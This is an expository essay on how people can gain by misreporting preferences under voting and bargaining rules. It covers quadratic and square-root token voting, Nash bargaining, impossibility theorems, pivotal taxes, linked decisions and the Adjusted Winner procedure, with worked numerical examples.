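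He estimates that in a referendum the size of California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage, three to seven people with extreme preferences could do serious damage by colluding if nobody else expected it. That makes the mechanism only slightly more resistant to collusion than the rivals he considers, which two colluders can defeat.

Collusion is harder in practice because members have a reason to cheat on each other. If the neighbour buys 6 votes as promised, Ann is £9 better off buying 3. Weyl expects this temptation to keep groups from doing much harm when neither side is the favourite. If one side is, cheating is less of a problem for the group, because once half of its members have bought their votes, the rest have more reason to buy theirs. Even so, he calculates that a group in the California example would need nearly 100 members before none of them wanted to back out, and the authorities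 might notice a group that large. Collusion is also harder because people who suspect a plot can buy more votes themselves. Weyl's figures come from approximations, which he says he has not proved rigorously.

Under quadratic voting, a rich person can save money by bribing others to buy votes for them. One person who wants 100 votes has to pay £10,000, but 100 people can buy one vote each for a total of £100. The rich person could cover their costs, add a generous reward and still save thousands. *Toward Web 4.0* reports numerical examples by Tamai and Kasahara in which quadratic voting was more vulnerable to collusion through bribery than linear voting.

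Someone who can pretend to be many people can manipulate a vote without accomplices. This matters in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote with digital tokens held in anonymous wallets. To limit the power of large holders, some DAO designers favour giving each wallet votes equal to the square root of its tokens. A wallet with 10,000 tokens then has 100 votes, but an owner who divides the tokens equally between 100 wallets gets 10 votes from each, or 1,000 in total.

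Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that charging a fee for each wallet doesn't solve the problem. If every wallet costs one token to set up and use, the owner can put one token in each of 5,000 wallets and get 5,000 votes. Twice as many tokens would give the owner twice as many votes, so power is again proportional to wealth, except for honest members who keep everything in one wallet. Using voting records from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange run by a DAO, Bennett and colleagues calculate that an attacker could win a $300 million vote under the square-root rule for about $75,000. With the same money in a single wallet, the attacker would have about 1/259 of the votes needed.

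## What can bargainers gain by lying when units cancel out?

The voting rules in the last section need a limit on what people report, because they add the reports up. Bargaining theory can do without one. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash described a bargain by the utilities people would get from each possible agreement and the utilities they would get if they failed to agree. His solution is the agreement that maximises

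(Ann's utility − her utility if talks fail) × (Ben's utility − his utility if talks fail).

If Ben multiplies all his utilities by ten, the Nash product becomes ten times larger for every agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product. If he adds a constant to them, it cancels out when we subtract his utility without an agreement. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, calls this kind of invariance a weak form of "nonmanipulability". It is weak because people can still lie about the shape of their utility functions.

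### Two solutions without a unit

Nash proved that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out:

- It never picks an agreement if another is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- It gives people equal utilities when their positions are interchangeable.
- It doesn't depend on anyone's unit or zero.
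- If some agreements turn out to be unavailable but the chosen one isn't among them, the choice stays the same.

The proof for two people uses the freedom to pick units. We can rescale the utilities so that failure gives each person 0 and the agreement with the largest product gives each person 1. No possible agreement then has utilities that sum to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such an agreement into the one that gives each person 1 would raise the product. The possible agreements therefore fit inside a larger set that contains every pair of utilities with a sum of at most 2. Ann's and Ben's positions in the larger set are interchangeable, so the first two conditions require the choice that gives each person 1. By the last condition, this is also the choice in the original set.

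Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky criticised the last condition and proposed another solution in 1975. It gives Ann and Ben the same proportion of their largest possible gains, and makes this proportion as large as possible. Each person's largest possible gain is the most they could gain without leaving the other worse off than if talks failed. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten multiplies both his gain and his largest possible gain by ten, so the proportion doesn't change.

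### Hiding risk aversion

Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide a cake, and neither gets any if they can't agree. Ann's true utility is the square root of her share, and Ben's is simply his share. If both are honest and Ann's share is x, Nash's solution maximises

√x × (1 − x),

which is largest when x = 1/3. If Ann instead reports that her utility is also equal to her share, the solution maximises x × (1 − x), and she gets half. Her true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

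The square root means that Ann dislikes risk. She would accept a quarter of the cake for certain instead of a coin toss for all of it, while Ben would insist on half. At an equal split, Ben would accept about a 2% risk of ending up with nothing in return for another hundredth of the cake, but Ann would accept only about 1%. Nash's solution moves cake to Ben until the two risks are equal, at about 1.5% each, which leaves Ann with a third. By claiming to be indifferent to risk, she hides her greater fear of a breakdown.

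| Ann's report | Ben's report | Ann's share (Nash) | Ann's share (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | Linear | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Linear | Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root | Square root | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear | Square root | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Ann and Ben each do better with the linear report, whatever the other reports. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that the pattern is general. Under both solutions, a bargainer does better if the opponent is replaced by someone who has the same preferences over riskless outcomes but dislikes risk more.

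Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analyzed what happens when everyone misreports their utility function. A risk-averse person's utility function is concave, meaning it rises less and less steeply. Under Nash's solution, reporting the least concave function consistent with one's known preferences is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other report whatever the opponent does. When people bargain over a single good that everyone wants, the least concave report is a straight line, so they all report the same thing and split the good equally.

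Neither person needs to guess what the other will say, and the outcome looks fair. But it would be the same whether Ann disliked risk slightly or strongly.

### When caution helps

Whether disliking risk hurts a bargainer depends on what the risks are. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that could turn out worse than no agreement. If Ann and Ben are negotiating a joint business that might lose money, a cautious Ann needs better terms to join, and Nash's solution may give them to her. She then has no reason to hide her caution and might even exaggerate it. Osborne finds a similar reversal when bargainers don't know each other's preferences and each holds out for the other to concede. Someone may then want to appear more averse to risk than they are.

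Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that even in the standard model, greater risk aversion does not always lead to worse terms. For any bargainer, they construct another who dislikes risk more in every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad, and who still gets better terms against every opponent. Ann therefore needs to hide her fear of getting nothing, but how she feels about a gamble between 60% and 80% of the cake may not hurt her.

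### Claiming to enjoy risk

Crawford and Varian's result also depends on a rule that people may report only risk-averse or risk-neutral utility functions. Suppose Ann reports her utility as her share of the cake raised to the power a, and Ben reports his as his share raised to the power b. If neither power is above 1, Nash's solution gives Ann a/(a + b) of the cake. Her share grows with a, so she reports the highest power the rule allows, which is 1.

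Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why someone willing to lie about their attitude to risk would not also claim to enjoy it, and his version of the game allows this. If the reports imply that some gamble would give Ann and Ben a pair of utilities that no guaranteed division could match, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Otherwise, Nash's solution applies.

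Nash's solution always gives each person at least half of their reported scale, where 0 means getting nothing and 1 means getting everything. Suppose it gave Ann only 0.4. Adding a 1% chance that she gets everything instead would raise her utility by 1.5% and lower Ben's by 1%. The product of their utilities would then increase, which is impossible because Nash's solution already maximizes it. Ben can exploit this guarantee by reporting his utility as the square of his share of the cake. Half of his reported scale is then about 71% of the cake, so he will get at least that much if they agree.

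Ann's best reply is to accept the remaining 29%. She can do this by reporting a function that always adds up to 1 with Ben's, so that the solution gives each of them 0.5 on their reported scales. Her true utility is then 0.54, slightly better than the 0.5 she would expect from the coin toss. Neither can now gain by changing only their own report, so the two reports form a Nash equilibrium.

Any other division can also be an equilibrium outcome if both people like it at least as much as the coin toss. With Ann's and Ben's true utilities, that includes every division in which Ann gets between a quarter and a half. The equal split is therefore the best in this range for Ann, and Gómez concludes that banning claims to enjoy risk favours the person who dislikes risk more. Without the ban, it matters who commits first. If Ben can commit to his claim first, he can push Ann down to a quarter.

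They can also both claim too much. If each reports the cube of their share as their utility, each demands at least 79% of the cake, and the coin toss decides. This is also an equilibrium, since anyone who gave in would get at most 21%. But it wastes utility, because both would prefer to give Ann 30% of the cake and Ben 70%.

### Lying about several goods

Everyone knows that Ann prefers more cake to less, so she can lie only about how she feels about gambles. With two or more goods, she can also lie about which goods she prefers, and no single report is best against every report Ben might make.

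Suppose there are eight cheeses and eight loaves to divide, and Ann and Ben get nothing if they can't agree. Ann's true utility is the fourth root of her cheeses times her loaves. Ben likes cheese more, and his utility is

(cheeses)^(5/6) × (loaves)^(1/6).

If both report their utilities honestly, Nash's solution gives Ann about 1.8 cheeses and 4.8 loaves. She does badly because she dislikes risk more than Ben does.

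If they each received £12 to spend at a market where a cheese costs £2 and a loaf £1, Ann would spend half her money on each good, buying 3 cheeses and 6 loaves. Ben would spend five sixths of his on cheese, buying 5 cheeses and 2 loaves. Together they would buy exactly what is available. Economists call this an equal-income competitive equilibrium. It is attractive because no other division would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, and because neither would prefer the other's goods, which they could have bought instead.

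Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that an outcome like this is always an equilibrium of the distortion game, in which each party chooses which utility function to report and a fixed rule turns the reports into an outcome. His proof covers a class of rules that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. (He allows for a technical complication, which is that nobody may buy more of a good than exists.)

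The reports that support it are linear, with the market prices as weights. Suppose Ben reports that each cheese adds 2 to his utility and each loaf adds 1. All the goods together are then worth 24 on his reported scale. The rule guarantees him at least half of that, so Ann can't get goods worth more than £12, whatever she reports. The best she can do within that limit is 3 cheeses and 6 loaves. If she makes the same report as Ben, all divisions that give each of them £12 worth of goods are equally good according to the reports, and a tie-breaking rule lets them settle on the one they both propose. Ben faces the same limit given Ann's report, so neither has a reason to change their report.

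Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends this to any number of people who already own goods and want to trade them. Judged by the reports, the rule only has to be efficient and leave no one worse off than they would be without a deal. If Ben reports the market prices as his utilities, no such rule can leave him with goods worth less at those prices than the ones he started with. Ann can therefore get only what she could have afforded in the market.

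Conversely, under a mild condition, any equilibrium in linear reports must give a market outcome for people's true utilities. Suppose Ann and Ben report different rates of exchange between cheese and bread. An efficient rule would then keep moving goods between them until one of them had none of something. Kıbrıs assumes that everyone truly prefers any bundle containing some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. The person who ran out would have done better to be honest, since the rule would then have left them at least as well off as they started. So everyone must report the same rates. Each person could then have had any bundle worth as much as their own goods by changing their report. Since nobody wants to change, each must already have their favourite of those bundles.

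### A different lie, the same split

Relative utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, also ignores the units people use, but it rewards a different lie. If Ann and Ben report honestly, the rule maximises √x + (1 − x), and Ann gets a quarter of the cake. Suppose she instead claims that nine tenths of the cake is all she could want, and that her utility rises steadily from 0 to 1 as her share grows to that amount. Each slice up to that point now adds more to her reported utility than it takes from Ben's, so she gets nine tenths. Under Nash's solution she gained by hiding her dislike of risk, but here she gains by claiming to be easily satisfied, which makes her look averse to gambling for more.

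Ben can answer by claiming that eight tenths is all he could want. Each slice up to that amount then adds more to his scale than to Ann's, so he gets eight tenths and she gets the rest. They can keep undercutting each other until both claim to want only half. Both then get half, and neither can do better. If Ann again claimed to want more than half, each slice would add less to her scale than it would take from Ben's.

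Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proved a general version for any number of people and goods. When people report strategically to a relative utilitarian planner, every equal-income market outcome for their true utilities is an equilibrium outcome. He also gave conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes when nobody chooses their report at random.

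Equal-income market outcomes are also equilibria under other rules. Lahiri (1989), in *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities*, found this for two people who send their reports to a planner who picks fair divisions. Velez and Thomson, in *Let them cheat!*, study a rule that makes people's sacrifices equal and as small as possible, where each person's sacrifice is the size of the set of bundles they would have preferred to their own. The equilibria of this rule are exactly the equal-income market outcomes, as long as people want more of every good when they become richer.

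This weakens some arguments about which rule to choose. For example, Pivato shows that, under certain assumptions about the future, someone who expects to face many different bargains, and to be on either side of each, would do better on average under relative utilitarianism than under any other rule that ignores units. But his calculation uses people's true utilities. If people report strategically and reach a market outcome under either rule, relative utilitarianism loses this advantage over Nash's solution.

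It also means a planner can't learn from the reports how much anyone cares. In the example with cheeses and loaves, Ann and Ben submit identical utility functions, although he likes cheese much more than she does and she dislikes risk more than he does. Their reports reflect the market prices, which depend on both people's tastes. If cheese brought Ben ten times as much happiness as it brought Ann, the prices, the reports and the division would all stay the same. The division still responds to what each of them prefers because they chose their reports to get what they wanted, and the planner never needed to compare their utilities.

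### Equilibria that go wrong

Reporting market prices is a good strategy only if the other person does it too, and the right prices depend on everyone's true preferences. Kıbrıs's bargainers don't know each other's preferences, so it is unclear how they would find those prices. He suggests that a planner could tell people about the equilibria in linear reports, or allow only linear reports. That might help them coordinate, but it also means giving up on measuring intensity. Without such a restriction, there may be other equilibria. According to Gómez, Sobel gave an ordinary example in which the reports aren't linear, and nobody has described the full set of equilibria for several goods.

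Collecting reports and calculating the market outcome directly can work less well. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, presents a theorem by Leonid Hurwicz about two people who trade two goods this way. Each can pretend to be less eager to trade in order to get a better price. The honest market outcome is one equilibrium, but so is every other outcome in a lens-shaped region that stretches from there to no trade, and much of that region is wasteful.

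Lying can leave a public good, which everyone enjoys at once, unfunded even when all the reports are linear. Suppose Ann and Ben would each get 60p of benefit from the first pound spent on a park, and less from later pounds. They should spend something, since the first pound brings £1.20 of benefit in total. But if both report a benefit of only 30p, the reported total is 60p and the rule funds no park. Ann can't fix this by telling the truth or even by exaggerating, because the rule won't make Ben pay more than 30p of each pound. She would have to pay at least 70p for something worth 60p to her, and Ben faces the same problem. Kıbrıs rules out such cases by assuming that people would never be content with no park at all, which is a much stronger assumption for parks than for food.

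These results all also assume that everybody is strategic. In *Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market*, Velez (2015) studies what happens when some people are honest, under rules that allocate objects and money by calculating an equal-income market outcome from the reports. The strategic players coordinate on the true market outcomes that suit them best, at the honest players' expense. The honest players still have some protection, and usually end up better off than in the worst outcome the others could have forced on them.

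## Can any rule use reported intensities and be proof against lying?

Every rule so far that uses reported intensities rewards some lie, unless people's beliefs happen to suit the rule. Economists have proved that hardly any rule can avoid rewarding lies when there are three or more options and no money changes hands. Their proofs cover every way of rescaling utilities.

### Rules without chance

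In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of three features:

- Somebody can gain in some situation by reporting a false ranking.
- One person always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- No more than two options can ever win.

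A majority vote between two options has only the third feature. Nobody gains by voting for the option they like less, but the result doesn't depend on how much anyone cares.

Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't help make a rule strategy-proof. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives the reason in a footnote. Suppose Ann can report utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 for A, B and C, or 1, 0.2 and 0. If the first report makes A win and the second makes B win, Ann will send the first even if the second is true. A strategy-proof rule must therefore pick the same winner for both reports. As long as nobody is indifferent between options, such a rule can use only voters' rankings, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

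Normalisation doesn't avoid this. If the planner rescales the reports so that everyone's range or variance is equal, the rescaling is just one step in a rule that picks a winner from the reports. If the planner then adds up the rescaled utilities, any option can win, because it has the largest sum when everybody likes it best. So unless one person always gets their way, somebody can gain by lying in some situation.

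### Rules that use chance

A rule can also turn the reports into a lottery over the options. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two examples under which no voter ever gains by lying. One draws a ballot at random and chooses that voter's favourite. The other draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them using the ballots already cast. The second rule can reject an option that everybody likes best if that option isn't drawn.

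Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule based on rankings is a mixture of rules in which either one person's ballot determines the outcome or only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one when everybody prefers another, only random dictatorship remains, which picks a person at random with fixed probabilities and chooses that person's favourite. If the rule must also never produce a lottery when everybody would prefer a different lottery, only ordinary dictatorship remains.

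These results are about rankings, but a planner who can use lotteries has a new way to use intensities. Suppose Cara likes X best and Z least, and gives Y a utility of m on a scale from 0 to 1. Ehlers and colleagues describe a rule that chooses between two lotteries for her. The first gives X and Y a 25% chance each and Z a 50% chance, so it is worth 0.25 + 0.25m to her. The second gives Y a 75% chance and Z a 25% chance, so it is worth 0.75m. She prefers the first when m is below 0.5 and the second when it is above. If the planner asks for m and picks the lottery she would prefer at that m, she has no reason to lie. But neither lottery gives her X for certain, even if she is the only person affected.

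In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that this drawback is unavoidable. His theorem, as stated in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007), applies when there are at least three options, everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, and everyone has a single favourite. People may report any such utilities, and they judge lotteries by expected utility. A rule is unanimous if it chooses an option for certain whenever that option is everybody's favourite. The only rules that are both unanimous and strategy-proof are random dictatorships.

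(If people can have several favourites, each person who might be dictator has some freedom in dividing their chance between them, and not every way of dividing it is strategy-proof.)

### Why a compromise gets no chance

The proof by Dutta and colleagues starts with two people. Suppose Ann's favourite is A, while Ben's utilities are 1 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. If Ben claimed that A was his favourite, he would get A for certain, and so a utility of 0.99. An honest report must give him at least that much expected utility, so C can have at most a 1% chance. As the gap between Ben's top two options shrinks, A and B get nearly all the probability.

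Ann's feelings about B and C can't affect how the rule divides this probability, because if one report with A at the top gave A a better chance than another, she would always send that one. Similar arguments show that the division is the same for every pair of favourites. (Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) corrected one of these arguments in an erratum.) Suppose Ann's favourite and Ben's each get 50%.

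Now suppose that Ann and Ben both put C just behind their favourites, and that the rule gives A 40%, B 40% and C 20%. Ann would then have a reason to lie if her true favourite were C, with A just behind and B at 0. An honest report would give her a 50% chance of C and a 50% chance of B. Pretending that A is her favourite, with C just behind, would give her a 60% chance of getting A or C, which she values almost equally.

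To prevent this, A and C together must get no more than Ann's 50%. For the same reason, B and C together must get no more than Ben's 50%. Since the chances of all three add up to 100%, C must get nothing. C also can't have any chance when people like it less, because under a strategy-proof rule, raising an option's reported utility never lowers its probability. Dutta and colleagues extend the result to larger groups by treating two people as one.

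They show how badly a random dictatorship can do, using an example of 1,000 voters who all have different favourites but agree on a second choice. A random dictatorship never picks that second choice. If every voter gives their own favourite 1, the second choice 0.99 and the other voters' favourites 0, each voter's expected utility is only 0.001, because each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dictator.

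The proof assumes that utilities can be arbitrarily close together. Suppose instead that people can't tell two options apart unless their utilities differ by at least a tenth of the scale. Dutta and colleagues construct a strategy-proof rule for two people and three options that gives a compromise some chance of being chosen if both rate it at 0.5 or more. But the compromise's chance can't exceed 1/11 (about 9%), because otherwise the lie in the proof would benefit the liar again. This limit falls towards zero as the smallest noticeable difference shrinks.

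Hylland's theorem assumes that utilities already run from 0 to 1, but letting people report on any scale would help the planner very little. Ehlers and colleagues prove that a strategy-proof rule must give the same result when someone multiplies their utilities by ten, except in rare borderline cases. One such case is when Cara gives Y exactly 0.5. She then doesn't mind which lottery she gets, so the planner could choose one based on the size of her numbers. Even these exceptions disappear if small changes in intensity must cause only small changes in the lottery. A stronger version of this condition rules out any use of intensities.

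Similar limits hold in related settings. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (2024) shows that a truthful rule for allocating goods can't use intensities if the names of the goods make no difference and people can't change what others get without changing what they get themselves. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the random dictatorship result to rules that choose sets of options instead of single ones.

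### Honest only on average

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, show that even if a planner weakens strategy-proofness, only dictatorial rules qualify when the rule must also be efficient in advance. The weaker requirement is that honesty is best on average for each person, given what people believe about each other and provided the others are honest. A rule is efficient in advance if, before people learn their preferences, no other rule would give someone more utility on average and nobody less.

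The theorem holds for two or more people and two or more options, and it allows people's preferences to be correlated, but it assumes that every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 is possible. A rule that is efficient in advance must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Unless one person has all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of at most a half. That person gains by reporting 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst, even if their true utilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

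Fixing the variance of people's reports can make honesty best on average, by the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument. But the resulting rule isn't efficient in this sense, because it gives Ann as much influence when she hardly cares as when she cares a lot.

Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, find a limited use for intensities in a choice between a reform and the status quo. Suppose Ann and Ben are each equally likely to gain 10 from the reform or lose 100, while Cara is equally likely to gain or lose 1. If the rule has to treat everyone alike and uses only who is in favour, it should require unanimity, because an opponent probably stands to lose 100. The average total gain is then (10 + 10 + 1)/8, or about 2.6.

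Their rule also passes the reform when two people report 10 and the third reports −1, which raises the average to 5. To keep people honest, it must also pass the reform after some strange combinations of reports, such as three reports of −100. These combinations don't occur when everyone is honest, but they affect what a liar can expect. As a result, someone who favours the reform has the same chance of getting it whether they report 1 or 10.

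With two voters, or with voters whose preferences all follow the same probabilities, intensities don't help. The rule is also sensitive to those probabilities, which everybody has to know. Azrieli and colleagues note that requiring strategy-proofness would exclude it.

### Paying for the harm to others

Suppose Ann would pay up to £30 for a playground instead of a car park, and Ben would pay up to £20 for the car park. Under a pivotal tax, each reports an amount and the side with the larger total wins. Anyone whose report changed the result pays the net loss it caused the others, as measured by the others' reports. Ann wins and pays £20, because Ben would have got his car park without her, and she is still £10 better off.

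Her report affects whether she wins, but not the price. If she reports £25 or £100, she still wins and pays £20. If she reports £15, she loses a playground worth £30 to her that she could have had for £20. Ben could win by reporting £35, but he would have to pay £30 for a car park worth £20 to him. Honesty is therefore best whatever the other person reports, and unlike in quadratic voting, nobody needs to guess how close the vote will be.

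Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, credit Edward Clarke with discovering the tax and trace the idea behind it to William Vickrey. The tax avoids Hylland's theorem because an outcome now includes payments, and the rule relies on everyone valuing money in a known way. The rule measures willingness to pay, so Ann may win only because she can spare £30 more easily than Ben can spare £20.

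The method also assumes that making a payment doesn't change what the options are worth to someone. Tideman and Tullock describe a voter who would pay $32 for A instead of B and $22 for B instead of C, but only $50 for A instead of C, because paying for one improvement leaves less money for the next. No single set of values for A, B and C fits all three amounts. If the planner asked about each pair separately, the totals could favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

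The planner can't give the tax to Ben either. If he received whatever Ann paid, he would gain by reporting £29, because he would then collect £29. Tideman and Tullock say that the money must be wasted or given to people who aren't voting, although sharing it equally would have little effect with more than about 100 voters. Compensating Ben for losing would also give him a reason to exaggerate his loss.

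The tax also fails against groups. Suppose Ann and Cara would each pay only £10 for the playground, while Ben would pay £60 for the car park. If Ann and Cara both report £100, they win, and neither pays any tax, because the other's £100 would have beaten Ben's £60 on its own. Tideman and Tullock accept that coalitions can exploit their process, and say the same of every other process they know of.

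### Rationing strong reports

If a group has many decisions to make, the planner can use intensities without money. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) consider two people who face a series of choices between a and b. For each choice, a person's utility for b minus their utility for a is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The planner wants to choose the option with the larger total utility, and toss a coin if there is a tie.

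With only one decision, everybody who cares mildly would claim to care strongly. But with 100 decisions, the planner can require each person to report each of the four numbers exactly 25 times. Ann then can't exaggerate everywhere, because she has only 25 reports of 2. If she uses one on a decision where her true value is 1, she has one fewer for a decision where it is 2.

Suppose Ben's report on any given decision is equally likely to be each of the four numbers. If Ann reports 2, b wins with a probability of 7/8. If she reports 1, the probability is 5/8. Consider two decisions on which her true values are 2 and 1:

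| Ann's reports | Average value to Ann |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (honest) | 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 |
| 1 and 2 (swapped) | 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125 |

Swapping leaves her 0.25 worse off. In this example, rationing the reports is a modest improvement over ordinary voting. If they voted on each decision and tossed a coin when they disagreed, Ann would get her way three quarters of the time, however much she cared. That would give her an average of 1.125 per decision, compared with about 1.19 under the rationed reports.

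The method works for any target rule that is efficient in advance. If Ann swaps two reports, the others still face the same mixture of reports from her, so their average utility doesn't change. If the swap made her better off, the planner could have improved the target rule for her without making anyone else worse off, so the rule wouldn't have been efficient.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as the ration allows. Every other equilibrium gives people almost the same average utilities, and the most any coalition's members can gain shrinks towards zero. With three or more people, the planner also has to check for groups whose reports are suspiciously related and replace those reports with random ones.

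The ration still forces some lies. If Ann really feels strongly in favour of b on 30 of the 100 decisions, she has to report something else on five of them. The proportion of forced lies falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes about four times as many decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found that the original paper's limit on the number of lies was too strict, but that the theorem holds with a looser one.

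The method relies on strong assumptions. The planner has to know how often each person has each kind of preference. Preferences have to be independent across people and across decisions, and nobody's utility may depend on what others privately know. Each person's total utility has to be the sum of their utilities from the separate decisions. In this form, the method also requires the decisions to be copies of the same problem, so a town that faces one huge decision and 99 trivial ones can't use it.

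Jackson and Sonnenschein say that the method needs no comparisons between people, since Ann only compares one of her own decisions with another. But the planner still has to choose a target, and in the example the target treats Ann's 2 as larger than Ben's 1. As with a budget of squares, Ben cannot show that he cares ten times as much as Ann. He will also get a larger ration of strong reports if he can persuade the planner that he often cares strongly.

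### Making lies risky

A planner may not need to remove every profitable lie if people are afraid that lying will backfire. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) defines a manipulation as safe if it leaves the liar no worse off than honesty would, whatever the others report. It is profitable if it makes the liar better off for at least one combination of the others' reports. A rule's degree is the smallest number of other people's reports someone would have to know to find a lie that is both safe and profitable. If no amount of knowledge is enough, the degree equals the number of people, and the rule is strategy-proof.

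One of their examples is a rule that gives each of several objects to the person who reports the highest value for it. If the planner only caps each reported value, at 100 for example, the degree is 0. Ann can report 100 for everything without knowing anything about the other people. This may win her an object she would otherwise have lost, and it can't leave her worse off.

If everyone's values must add up to the same total, the degree rises to 1 when there are at least three objects. Suppose the total is 100, and a painting, a piano and a clock are worth 50, 30 and 20 to Ann. To exaggerate the painting's value, she has to lower another number, so she might report 60, 20 and 20. But if everyone else reports 0, 25 and 75, she wins only the painting, when she would have won the piano too by reporting honestly. Hartman and colleagues show that, for any lie, the others' reports could leave the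 liar worse off than if she had been honest.

Knowing one other person's report can remove the risk of lying. Suppose Ann learns that Ben will report 0, 55 and 45. She can't win the piano or the clock with an honest report, so she loses nothing by reporting 100 for the painting and 0 for the rest. If Cara reports 70 for the painting, Ann wins it with this lie but would have lost it with her honest 50.

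A degree of 1 is therefore a small improvement on 0, since Ann may need to know only one person's report. The degree also covers only lies that are completely safe. Someone willing to take risks can still gain on average by lying, as Ann did when she put her whole fixed total on the issue she cared about more.

Hartman and colleagues design another allocation rule with a degree of one less than the number of people, so a liar needs to know everybody else's report to lie safely. The rule uses the binary digits of the reported values to pick one person to favour and another to disfavour. Any lie might turn the liar from the favoured person into the disfavoured one, depending on a report they haven't seen. This uncertainty discourages lying, but the rule works only if the planner neither normalises nor caps the values.

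### When lying helps

In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen (2015) rejects the assumption that voting rules should discourage strategic votes. He accepts the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem but argues that strategic voting usually does more good than harm, because it lets people express how strongly they hold their preferences on ballots that have no place to record this.

Suppose nine people each vote for one of three candidates, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

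| Number of voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

If everyone votes for their favourite, X wins with four votes, although Y has the largest sum of utilities (5.2, compared with 4 for X and 2 for Z). If Z's two supporters realise that Z is unlikely to win and vote for Y, then Y wins with five votes. They lose little by switching because they like Y nearly as much as Z. If they gave Y a utility of only 0.1, they would be more reluctant to switch, and X would have the largest sum.

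Lehtinen's evidence comes from computer simulations published in 2007 and 2008. He modelled how voters with given utilities would vote if they were sincere, and if they were strategic but had incomplete information about the others. He then compared how often each kind of voting elected the candidate with the largest sum of utilities. Strategic voting did so more often under every common voting rule he had studied. Broadly acceptable candidates attract more strategic votes than candidates with passionate supporters and many enemies.

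This defence works best for rules that require little information from voters. In range voting, honest ballots on a 0 to 1 scale would always elect the candidate with the largest sum of utilities on that scale, so strategic votes could never improve the result. Lehtinen replies that range voting is too easy to manipulate for anyone to count on honest ballots.

Lehtinen's conclusion also depends on comparing utilities between people. The simulations need a standard for the best candidate, and he argues that everyone's utilities should count on roughly the same scale because everyone has one vote. He allows one voter's utility to count up to twice as much as another's, and expects random differences of this kind not to change his conclusion.

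A systematic difference could matter more. If the utilities of X's four supporters count 1.5 times as much as everyone else's, which is within his limit, the sums become 6 for X and 5.4 for Y. The strategic votes for Y then replace the best candidate with a worse one, although nobody's preferences or votes have changed.

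## What happens when people get a fixed budget of points?

In Lehtinen's simulations, voters who misreported often improved the result, so we need to check both whether people report honestly and whether the outcomes are good. Business schools, food banks and state legislators have used points to share out things that people couldn't just buy, and economists have tested similar rules in laboratories.

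### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed a procedure called Adjusted Winner for two people who have to divide several things, such as a divorcing couple. Each of them spreads 100 points over the items. Suppose Ann and Ben report these values:

| Item | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 50 | 30 |
| Boat | 30 | 20 |
| Piano | 20 | 50 |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. Ann gets the cottage and the boat, worth 80 to her, and Ben gets the piano, worth 50 to him. Ann then has to hand things over until their totals match, starting with the item for which the ratio of her points to Ben's is smallest. The ratio is 1.5 for the boat and about 1.67 for the cottage, so she starts with the boat. If she gives up 60% of it (they could sell it and divide the money), both have 62 points.

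If two people report honestly, the Adjusted Winner procedure produces a division where neither would rather have the other's share, and no other division is better for one without being worse for the other. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) also mentions a finding that the agreement between Israel and Egypt during Jimmy Carter's presidency was very close to what the procedure would have recommended.

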